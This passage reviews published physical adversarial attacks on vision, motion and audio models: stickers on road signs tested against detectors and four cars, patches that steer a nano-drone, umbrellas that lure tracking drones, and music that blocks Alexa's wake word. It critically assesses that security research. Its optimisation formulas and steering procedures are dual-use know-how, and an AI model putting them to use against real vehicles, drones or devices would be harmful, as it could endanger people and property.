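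They had also made the task easier by cropping every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures roughly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract design produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN, down from 100%, and in 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 80%. The networks still gave a wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

### The dispute over detectors

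In a moving car, the software first has to find the sign in an uncropped picture, using an object detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

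Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the difficulty. Cropping every sign to its edges and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a sign 12 m away look much like one 3 m away, only less sharp. A detector draws its boxes inaccurately, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time. Detectors also use the background, and YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to change more pixels. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector.

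However, Eykholt and colleagues had not designed their signs to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The test showed that a pattern computed on a small classifier did not transfer to a detector, but it did not show whether a pattern computed on the detector would fool it. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, and two months later they fooled both detectors.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). This detector divides a picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. The detector misses a stop sign only if no box reaches the detection threshold for one, so they used the highest stop-sign probability in any box as the loss. They also placed and rotated the sign at random while searching for a pattern, because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within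 the picture. A smoothness term made the pattern less pixelated and effective from farther away.

They began filming each altered sign from 9 m away and stopped when it left the picture. The stickers in this test were two rectangles, one above the word "STOP" and one below. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the stop sign. They generated the perturbations using YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

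| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results counter the claim that nobody had fooled a detector with a physical object, but the rates probably overstate the effect of the patterns. Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same places. YOLO had missed many unaltered signs in Lu and colleagues' earlier printed test, so some of the misses here may be unrelated to the attack, which matters most for the 18.9% rate. The perturbation also failed in poor light and at long distances or sharp angles, where the camera recorded the sign's shape and lettering but not the detail of the pattern.

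*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes another physical attack on Faster R-CNN, with changes that a person would probably notice. By 2019, three groups had made signs that fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review from that year, still repeats the claim that adversarial road signs are "currently not dangerous" to detectors, which is true of Eykholt and colleagues' first signs.

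Neither side of this dispute exactly describes a classifier on a microcontroller. The classifier usually receives the whole frame, with no detector or person to crop it, so the sign can appear anywhere and at any size. An attacker would therefore have to design the pattern for changing positions, as for a detector, but would need to change only one prediction instead of suppressing 1,805 boxes.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

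*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car under real driving conditions. A result from one car is weak evidence about others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) repeated such attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They don't reveal which car gave which result, but all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

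They chose three published methods for hiding a sign, all of which had fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests: the 2018 version of RP2, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and one by Jia and colleagues (2022). Since the cars' software is secret, they computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They attached the printed patterns to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park and drove towards the signs in sunshine at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away.

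Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. Wang and colleagues attacked these five functions using three methods and two surrogates, which gave 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, and the three runs always agreed. The table shows how many combinations hid the sign.

| Method | Transfer rate in the original work | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
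|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original work. Success against research models was a poor guide to success against these cars. The method with the highest rate on research models failed on every car, although Jia and colleagues had reported success on a car they did not name. RP2, which had the lowest rate on research models, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs.

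Wang and colleagues call the two successes highly reliable, but three runs each is weak evidence for that. A pattern that works 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in 20. The 84 failures in 84 runs are stronger evidence, though they all come from the same roof in similar light.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. Different models of one brand may well use different software, so "at least" is not justified.

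### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suggest that many attacks failed because cars store signs they have already detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 always behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears.

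With such a memory, a hiding attack must work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. Suppose the car can detect a sign from a distance d, which Wang and colleagues divide into n equal stretches. Let fᵢ be the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to store a sign. Their estimates of the overall success rates are

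Hiding a real sign: ∏ fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

Making a false sign appear: 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / (n·v·t))

For example, Wang and colleagues measured RP2 against YOLO v2, the model it was designed for, in six stretches of 5 m. From the nearest stretch to the farthest, RP2 hid the stop sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, an average of 56.8%. But if the car travels at 25 mph and needs one second to store a sign, the exponent is 0.45 and the formula gives about 10%. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and storage times, most of them shorter than a second, and got 6.6%.

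The formula treats each opportunity to detect the sign as independent. But a pattern that fools the detector at 12 m will probably also fool it at 11 m, so the formula probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed and overstates how often false signs do.

The memory can't explain all the failures on the roof either, because all six attacks on car 1 failed and it had no such memory. Both successful attacks were against car 2, which did have one. The patterns may have transferred badly to most of the cars' networks, regardless of what the cars did with a detection afterwards.

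Wang and colleagues kept to the car park's low speed limit, which also made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, against less than five seconds at 25 mph, so it has many more opportunities to detect the sign. For the RP2 pattern in the example, the formula gives a success rate of about one in 78,000 at 5 mph. Patterns that failed on the roof might therefore do better at higher speeds on a road.

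Their definition of success was also strict for stop signs, because an attack failed if the car displayed the sign at any moment before passing it. At 25 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 20 m to stop. The RP2 pattern in the example hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m and lost most of its effect only within 15 m. If the car first displayed the sign within 15 m, the attack would count as a failure, although the car could no longer stop in time. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Adversarial Example in Physical World* describes the same problem in a video of the 2017 stickers, where LISA-CNN recognised the stop sign only when the car was too close to stop reliably.

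The opposite is true of false signs, because the car stores a sign after one brief detection. By the second formula, a poster that fooled a detector in fewer than 70% of frames would register as a sign in 98.2% of approaches. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, although their analysis makes these the more promising attack. They also left out attacks that, like the original stickers, turn one sign into another. The result of those would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory.

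### What stands between a missed sign and a crash

A car that misses a stop sign could hit another car at the junction, and one that misses a 25 mph sign could drive too fast through a residential area or past a school. A false stop sign could cause sudden braking. In most cars on sale, however, sign recognition only informs the driver, who can also see the sign. A crash would then require the driver to miss the sign too and someone else to be in the way.

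The risk grows when the car reacts to signs automatically. Wang and colleagues name Tesla as an example of a system that tries to do this. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack on a different Tesla function, in which markings on the road led Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. In such cases, the driver has to notice the mistake and intervene, which is harder than ignoring a wrong symbol on the dashboard.

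Software can also provide some protection. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder, but carefully made adversarial examples still succeed. A map that lists stop signs could reveal when the camera has missed one. However, Wang and colleagues looked up the sign recognition systems of 13 car brands and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system used anything besides the camera.

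None of these tests involved a microcontroller, as far as the published details show. Cars contain many microcontrollers, but these mostly run conventional programs for parts such as windows, airbags and brakes. Driver-assistance cameras generally send images to much larger processors, because a detector needs far more memory than a microcontroller has. A 448 by 448 colour image, the input size Lu and colleagues give for YOLO, takes up 588 KB at 8 bits per value. The image alone would exceed the working memory of the smallest board in the 2024 survey. A microcontroller in a car could run a model for a narrower task, such as recognising a few spoken commands.

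The danger in the survey's example, where a car misses a road sign and crashes, is therefore real, but it doesn't come from TinyML, because the network that reads the signs almost certainly runs on a larger chip.

### A bag over the sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign. These methods take less effort and expertise than computing a perturbation, and they don't depend on which model the car uses.

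The same work argues that carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and detectors miss a few ordinary signs. Some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car must therefore cope when its sign recognition fails, whatever the cause. On this view, making a classifier more resistant to tiny perturbations would be a mistake if that made it worse at recognising ordinary signs.

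Stickers that look like graffiti, such as those Eykholt and colleagues used, may stay up longer than a bag over a stop sign. A bag affects every driver, so someone will soon remove it. People are used to graffiti and can still read the sign beneath it, so the stickers might stay up for months and mislead only machines. The critics accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. This favours stickers only if they work, and they usually didn't on the four cars. The attacker would also have to find out which cars the stickers fool, whereas a bag works on all of them.

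The objection applies even more strongly to many devices with microcontrollers. A burglar can keep a doorbell camera from detecting anyone by sticking tape over the lens. An adversarial pattern is worth the trouble only if the burglar can't reach the camera unseen, or if the owner would notice the tape.

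## Printed patches flown in front of a nano-drone

An attacker who mounts a pattern on a drone can choose where it appears in the victim's view, whereas a pattern on a road sign has to work from whatever distance and angle the car approaches. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, designed such patches on image files. Later that year, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, flew them in front of a palm-sized drone to lead it away from the person it was following. The drone's network is small enough for a low-power chip, so this case is closer to microcontrollers than the tests on cars are.

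### A network that follows a person

The attacked drone is a Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs 27 g and measures 10 cm across. Its network, PULP-Frontnet, comes from *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation* (Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2021). The network uses a single greyscale image to estimate how far ahead, how far to the side and how high a person is, in metres, and which direction the person is facing. The drone then flies at up to 1 m per second towards a point 1.3 m in front of the person.

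Palossi and colleagues built three int-8 versions. The last column gives the drone's median distance from its intended position as it followed a person along a set path.

| Version | Input, in pixels | Parameters | Memory | Position error in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160×32 | 160 × 96 | 303,000 | 499 KB | 0.41 m |
| 160×16 | 160 × 96 | 78,000 | 184 KB | 0.61 m |
| 80×32 | 80 × 48 | 299,000 | 348 KB | 0.63 m |

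Even when a motion-capture system supplied the person's exact position, the error was 0.26 m, which means that much of the error comes from the flight control rather than the network.

The chip is a GAP8, which has one RISC-V core for general tasks, eight more that share the network's arithmetic, and 512 KB of main on-chip memory. It has no floating-point hardware. The largest version of the network processes 48 pictures a second on 96 mW, according to *Training on the Fly* (2024). The GAP8 has similar memory and power use to the microcontroller boards described earlier, but its eight extra cores let it run networks much faster, and its circuit board adds 8 MB of external memory for the weights. A second, ordinary microcontroller keeps the drone stable and controls its motors.

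### What the attacker aims for

PULP-Frontnet outputs a person's position, so in a targeted attack the attacker chooses a point, such as 1 m ahead and 1 m to one side, and tries to bring the estimate as close to it as possible. The result is an error in metres, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier either produces the chosen class or fails. An untargeted attack would only push the estimate away from the real person, without giving the attacker control over where the drone goes.

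For one patch P and several target points p̄ₖ, Hanfeld and colleagues minimise

L = average over pictures C of Σₖ ‖p̄ₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖

Here f is the network, and "place" pastes the patch into the picture. Tₖ holds a scale s and a shift (t_x, t_y) for target k, so a point (u, v) on the patch lands at (s·u + t_x, s·v + t_y). Tₖ omits rotation because a quadrotor can't hold a tilt without drifting sideways.

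This is a white-box attack, which is realistic here because the trained network is public. The pasting step is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through the network for the patch's pixels and for s, t_x and t_y. The attacker can therefore use one search to design the pattern and find where the attacking drone should hold it.

Averaging over many pictures makes the patch work wherever the person stands. For the flying version, Hanfeld and colleagues used 4,028 pictures from Palossi and colleagues' test set and 2,116 from their own laboratory, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They also added noise and random perspective distortion, a form of expectation over transformation, to imitate a patch moving in the air. Because the camera records only in greyscale, errors in a printer's colours matter less than in the earlier tests.

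The targets specify a position but not the direction the person is facing. This could weaken the attack against Palossi and colleagues' controller, which uses that direction to decide where to hover. If the estimated direction were wrong by 90°, the drone's destination would move by about 1.8 m. The direction may not matter for the simpler controller that Hanfeld and colleagues describe, which keeps the person in the centre of the picture.

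### Where to put the patch

Hanfeld and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the placement:

- Fixed: choose a random placement and optimise only the pattern, as in earlier work on hiding people from detectors.
- Joint: adjust the pattern and the placement together at every step.
- Split: improve the pattern, then hold it still while improving the current placement and 19 random ones, and keep the best. Repeat.
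- Hybrid: optimise both together, then search for better placements in the same way as the split method.

With one patch and two targets, the hybrid method's average error on unseen pictures was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. In follow-up work with several patches, these differences shrank to 14% and 0.5%. Hanfeld and colleagues prefer the joint method because random restarts made the split and hybrid methods 10 to 30 times slower. The fixed method was clearly the worst, which suggests that choosing the patch's position matters a lot.

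Hanfeld and colleagues also tried different starting patterns for the search. Three photographs of faces led to final errors of 0.024, 0.040 and 0.052, random noise to 0.053 and a white square to 0.099. They conclude that starting from a human figure helps, but one of the faces gave almost the same error as noise.

One patch worked well for up to about four targets. To reach more, the attacker can optimise several patches and show whichever suits the current target. During the search, the error L_m of each patch m gets the weight

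e^(−L_m) / Σ e^(−L_j)

If one patch misses a target by 0.1 m and another by 1 m, the first gets a weight of 71% and the second 29%. The weighted average is therefore lowest when at least one patch comes close to each target, so each patch can specialise in some of the targets. In tests with up to ten targets, three patches did much better than one, while five did only slightly better than three. One drone could carry four patches on the sides of a box.

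Some positions remained hard to reach with any number of patches, mostly those high up, low down or on the side of the picture where people seldom appeared in the data. An attacker can apparently make the network output common positions more easily than rare ones.

### Full-precision and quantized results

To see whether quantization weakens the attack, Hanfeld and colleagues optimised one set of patches on the full-precision network and another on the quantized one, then tested both sets on the quantized network. The table shows the average error.

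| Method | Optimised on full precision | Optimised on the quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Joint | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Split | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.051 |

The loss is defined as a distance in metres, so the best patch brought the estimate to within about 5 cm of the attacker's target. By comparison, the network's normal error for real people is about 20 cm in each horizontal direction. At least in image files, the patch controlled the output almost completely.

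Using the quantized network reduced the joint method's error by 12%. That is only 0.006, less than the standard deviation of 0.024, so it may be due to chance. The split method's error fell to a quarter, but an attacker could avoid depending on the quantized network by choosing the joint or hybrid method. A patch changes many pixels by large amounts, so rounding should affect it less than the faint perturbations Costa and Pinto tested.

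However, the "quantized" network in this comparison may not have behaved exactly like the one on the chip. Hanfeld and colleagues loaded its integer weights into a floating-point model, and they don't mention rounding the activations. Bernhard and colleagues found that this rounding is what causes gradient masking. The test therefore shows that patches still work when the weights are rounded, but it doesn't fully reproduce the GAP8's arithmetic.

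### Steering the victim

During the flight, the attacker repeatedly moves its drone according to a fixed policy:

1. For each usable pair of patch and target point, calculate where the victim would fly if its network reported exactly that point.
2. Choose the pair that would bring the victim closest to where the attacker wants it.
3. Use the camera's geometry and lens distortion to convert the patch's optimised size and place in the picture into a position in the room.
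4. Fly there and turn so that the chosen patch faces the victim.

This policy needs the positions of both drones at every moment. Researchers can measure them in a laboratory, but an attacker outside the laboratory would have to track the victim some other way.

An attacker who can choose the distance largely avoids the resolution problem that weakens patterns on signs. The victim's camera has a field of view of about 81°, so a patch 15 cm wide would cover 28 of the picture's 160 columns at half a metre and 7 at two metres. Hanfeld and colleagues do not report the printed size of their patches or the distance between the drones in flight.

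### Errors in flight

For the flights, the attacking drone carried two patches that Hanfeld and colleagues had optimised for five targets. They wanted the victim to follow a smooth curve that swung up to half a metre to either side, without changing its height or moving forwards or backwards. In each of three conditions, they measured the victim's average distance from this curve.

| In view of the victim | Average error | Standard deviation |
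|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Both | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The error was lowest, at 0.34 m, when the attack had to compete with a real person, but this was partly because the attack failed. In the second half of this test, the person drew the victim away from the attacking drone, and the person's own path happened to bring the victim closer to the curve.

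The errors are also large compared with the curve itself. If the curve was roughly a sine wave, a drone that hovered at its midpoint would have had an average error of about 0.32 m, lower than in any of the three conditions. But even a perfectly deceived victim would not have followed the curve exactly, since the best version of PULP-Frontnet had an error of 0.41 m when following a real person. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the errors to the drag of the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast.

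The flights show the victim drone following the other drone and at times ignoring a person in view, but not the full control that the digital results suggested was possible. Hanfeld and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated the flights or any test with a blank or random patch, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern. A photograph of a face would have been another useful control, because in the digital tests the starting photograph shifted the estimates even before optimisation.

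An attacker could also lead this drone away by walking in front of it. PULP-Frontnet cannot recognise a particular person, and it followed two people it had never seen in all 18 of Palossi and colleagues' test flights. The patch is useful mainly when the attacker can't be there, or when the drone's usual subject is also in view.

### Did the network run on the drone?

Hanfeld and colleagues do not say explicitly where the victim's network ran during the flights. They say they tested the quantized network because it is the version for the drone's hardware. They also refer to their own implementation of PULP-Frontnet and note that the original firmware is not public. These details suggest that they wrote new firmware and ran the quantized network on the GAP8. But the network could have run on a nearby computer, because the drone's circuit board also has a Wi-Fi transmitter, which Palossi and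 colleagues used to send pictures to a computer when they collected their data.

If the network ran on the GAP8, the flights show a physical attack changing the movement of a drone that used a cheap camera and an int-8 network on a microcontroller-class chip. If it ran on a computer, the flights still test the attack on a network small enough for such a chip, but not the effect of the chip's arithmetic, which the digital comparison suggests would be small. Either way, the evidence comes from one network, one laboratory and a few flights.

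### Umbrellas against larger trackers

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, used printed umbrellas to attack person-following drones larger than nano-drones. A tracking network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the printed pattern makes the network draw a smaller box on part of the umbrella, the drone reacts as if the person had moved away and comes closer.

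Suppose a person of height s_h is at distance d₀ when tracking starts. If the umbrella has width s_u and the box covers a fraction r of that width, the drone stops at

d = (s_u / s_h) · r · d₀

For a 1.7 m person with a 1 m umbrella at 12 m, a box half as wide as the umbrella would bring the drone to about 3.5 m. For the drone to come closer than that, the box must keep shrinking as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern on simulated views from decreasing distances, so that new detail becomes visible at each stage.

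They first tested this on four trackers they had full access to: three versions of SiamRPN, which uses convolutional layers, and MixFormer, a transformer. Their test drone carried a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and its camera delivered 640 by 480 pixels, 20 times as many as PULP-Frontnet's input. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box returned to its original size.

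From all seven starting points, the two umbrellas designed for a series of distances brought the drone to within half a metre, whereas the umbrellas without this feature never did. Xie and colleagues also report that every trial ended with the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun. But the starting points were between 6 and 12 m away, so some trials began within that range.

For the tests on commercial drones, they flew each of three models ten times without access to its tracking software.

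| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught the Mini with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella. These results are much better than those for the altered signs on cars, but the only umbrella that worked was the one made for MixFormer without the series of distances. Its pattern looks like a standing person.

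That resemblance may have mattered more than the optimisation. In digital tests on MixFormer, a plain photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella scored 46.3%, slightly more than the 42.0% for this type of pattern. The score averages success over a range of required box sizes and confidence levels. Xie and colleagues report no flights of commercial drones with such a photograph or with an ordinary umbrella. By the formula above, a drone that drew its box around a whole plain umbrella would move from 12 m to about 7 m, close enough to count as within range of the net gun. An ordinary umbrella is less likely to explain the crashes, because it would bring a drone that started at 2 m only to about 1.2 m.

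These umbrellas would need a different pattern to work on the Crazyflie, because PULP-Frontnet estimates the distance directly and draws no box. In principle, the same kind of attack is possible. If a patch made the network report a distance of 2 m however close the drone came, the drone would keep flying forwards to restore its usual 1.3 m until it hit the patch. Hanfeld and colleagues included a target 2 m straight ahead in their digital tests, but did not report trying this attack in flight.

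## Attacks on motion and sound sensors

Many microcontrollers have no camera. They recognise gestures with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, or spoken words with a microphone. The network receives a series of readings over time, and FGSM works on these as it does on pixels, by moving each number up or down by ε. An attacker who doesn't touch the wiring has to produce these changes by moving the device, playing a sound or interfering with the electronics from outside.

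### Gestures on an ESP32

Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, ran a gesture classifier on an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB of working memory. The network sorts hand movements into three classes (ring, wing and slope) and classifies 92.37% of ordinary test gestures correctly. The table shows its error rate on the ESP32 as the FGSM attack grew stronger.

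| Strength ε | Gestures misclassified | Rise above the ordinary error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.63% | – |
| 0.01 | 12.17% | 4.54 |
| 0.05 | 22.03% | 14.40 |
| 0.1 | 31.36% | 23.73 |
| 0.3 | 53.39% | 45.76 |
| 0.5 | 71.87% | 64.24 |
| 0.7 | 86.44% | 78.81 |
| 0.9 | 95.76% | 88.13 |

The weakest attack, with a strength of 0.01, raised the error rate by only about 4.5 percentage points. Most of these percentages are consistent with a test set of 118 gestures, which would mean nine errors without an attack and about five more with the weakest one. The results for strong attacks are more convincing. If the three classes are about equally common, random guessing would be wrong 67% of the time, and the network did worse than that at strengths of 0.5 and above. This suggests that the perturbation pushed the readings towards a wrong class as well as obscuring the gesture.

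Shah and colleagues don't give the units of the readings or say whether they were scaled, so it's hard to say how large a change of 0.9 is. If the readings are in g, each one changed by 8.8 m/s², almost as much as the pull of gravity. If they are in m/s², the change is about a tenth of that. If the readings were first scaled to between −1 and 1, the change is 45% of the full range. Shah and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible to the human eye, but without the units it's unclear whether a person holding the device would feel them.

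Shah and colleagues computed these readings on a host machine with a graphics processor, without moving the device. FGSM needs the complete recording of a gesture before it can start, and it sets the direction of the change separately for every reading on every axis. If the readings are in g and the sensor takes 25 a second, the device would have to shake by less than 2 mm either way where the direction alternates from one reading to the next, and travel 1.1 m where it stays the same for half a second. An attacker would have to add these movements to a gesture while someone else was making it. An attacker could also use sound, because an accelerometer measures how far a tiny mass on springs has shifted, and sound of the right pitch can shift it. Shah and colleagues didn't try this either.

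Shah and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer from powerful computers to tiny devices, and that hardware and model size hardly matter. At strength 0.9, the error was the same on both machines. But both machines ran the same trained network, which is a much easier case than the transfer between different models that Costa and Pinto measured. Shah and colleagues also trained a copy of the classifier from its answers, which reached 69.23% accuracy, but they report the attack only on the original. The copy has 38,000 parameters and takes up 84 KB on the chip, the same as the original. That is 2.2 bytes per parameter, so the chip probably stored 16-bit weights, and the test is weak evidence about int-8 networks.

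### What a room does to a sound

A microphone picks up a sound directly and then again as it bounces off the walls and furniture. If s is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, the recording is

recorded(n) = Σₖ r(k) · s(n − k) + noise(n)

Entry k of the room impulse response r gives the strength of the sound that arrives k samples late. An echo that travels 34 cm farther than the direct sound arrives 1 ms later. This delay weakens a 500 Hz tone, because the echo is half a cycle behind, and strengthens a 1,000 Hz tone. Moving the loudspeaker changes which tones are weakened, much as a new viewing angle moves a printed pattern onto different pixels.

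A loudspeaker reproduces an audio perturbation imperfectly, as a printer does a visual one. Small loudspeakers produce little bass, so any part of the perturbation at low frequencies is lost. Background noise acts like the noise in a camera's sensor, and its effect depends on its type as well as its strength. In simulations with a system that recognises people by their voices, *AS2T* (2022) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 69.7% to 1.3% as white noise rose from 20 dB below the signal to the signal's level. With background chatter at that level, the attack succeeded 73.4% of the time.

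The attacker also struggles to time the perturbation, because they don't know when someone will speak. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about 2 cm between samples, so moving the loudspeaker even slightly shifts the perturbation relative to the speech. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that timing errors under a millisecond can ruin a very faint perturbation.

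*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) tests how much each obstacle matters. Protopopov optimised recordings to make Wav2Vec2, a speech recogniser far too large for a microcontroller, transcribe them as a chosen phrase. During optimisation, he simulated more than 700 rooms, the limits of the loudspeaker and microphone, and random shifts in time. He then left out each simulated effect in turn, played each resulting recording ten times through a portable speaker, and recorded the playback on a laptop.

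| Simulated during the search | Exact phrase recognised | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| No loudspeaker or microphone | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| No time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| No rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% |

Ten plays of a single recording are too few to distinguish two successes from four, but the failure without simulated rooms is too large to be due to chance. Room echo was clearly the main obstacle here, but more echo doesn't always make a room safer. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks in three rooms, which worked best in the one where sound took longest to die away.

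Protopopov was also surprised to find that a term meant to hide the perturbation from human ears made it more effective. Without the term, the attack never produced the exact phrase. A likely reason is that the search stopped as soon as it found a perturbation that worked in simulation, which took one hour instead of 11.5. Even with the term, listeners could hear the perturbation as noise.

### Music that stops Alexa from hearing its name

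Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, sends speech to Amazon's servers only after a wake-word detector on the device recognises the assistant's name. Amazon updates this detector less often than the large speech recogniser on its servers. For these reasons, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked the detector in *Adversarial Music*. They built a surrogate detector from Amazon researchers' published designs and trained it first on large public collections of speech, then on a small amount of wake-word data, without using a device's outputs.

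Their perturbation was a piece of synthetic guitar music. They fixed the length of every note and used PGD to choose the pitches and volumes θ:

maximise over θ: E[ J(f(t(x + δ_θ)), y) − α · A(x, δ_θ) ]

Here δ_θ is the music, t is a randomly simulated room, and A penalises sounds that the speech would not mask for a human listener. The attack again uses expectation over transformation, with rooms instead of viewing angles.

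Li and colleagues report the results as an F1 score, which combines the share of wake words detected with the share of detections that were correct. Music added to the sound files lowered the surrogate's score from 95.5% to 11.7%. When played from a laptop in a home, the music lowered the surrogate's score from 93.4% to 11.0% and that of a real Amazon Echo from 92.5% to 11.0%, so the attack was about as effective through the air. The Echo's score under attack implies about eight false detections for every correct one, which is doubtful because Li and colleagues say false detections were uncommon. The share of wake words the Echo detected is easier to trust, and it fell from 92% to 10%.

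They also varied the volume and position of the laptop while two people said the wake word at about 70 dB. The table shows how often the Echo responded in 90 attempts, added up over nine positions of the speaker.

| Volume of music | Laptop 1.4 m from the Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dB | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 60 dB | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 dB | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40 dB | 33 | 35 | 39 |

The Echo still missed more than half of the wake words when the music played at 40 dB, with about a thirtieth of the voice's sound pressure.

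Unlike the tests of the flying patches, this one included a good control. Li and colleagues played real guitar music, random synthetic music and random notes from 2.3 m away at 70 dB, and the Echo responded in 264 of 270 attempts. The choice of notes, not the loudness, therefore kept the Echo from responding during the attack. The attack also depended on timing. The Echo always responded when the adversarial music started a second after the wake word, and never when it started a second before. An attacker can get around this by looping the music. When Li and colleagues did so, the Echo responded in 4 of 90 attempts.

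The Echo is a small computer with seven microphones, not a microcontroller, and its software may have changed in the seven years since the test. Even so, a wake-word detector is much closer than Wav2Vec2 to the models that microcontrollers run.

### Recent tests and small keyword models

No over-the-air test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a keyword-spotting network small enough for a microcontroller. The recent work is on large speech recognisers. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), phones recorded 100 altered utterances from a loudspeaker, and the recogniser got 78.23% of the words wrong, against 7.45% for unaltered speech. The test took place indoors at one volume, and the attacker supplied the whole recording, so didn't have to mix a sound with someone else's voice. To get round the timing problem, *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a short sound that plays before the speech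 and works whatever the person then says.

Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Room for Error* that research of this kind has neglected the shape and acoustics of rooms. In more than 8 million simulated trials, attacks that accounted for room acoustics raised the speech recognisers' word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms. Tests that ignore the room may therefore understate what a careful attacker can do.

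A small keyword model could be easier to disrupt than these recognisers. Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen point out in *SpotOn* that noise can garble an entire short keyword, while a recogniser can fall back on the rest of the sentence. Their example is a smart lock that opens when its owner tells it to close. Causing that error would take a targeted attack, and one of their benchmark targeted attacks assumes that the altered audio goes directly into the classifier.

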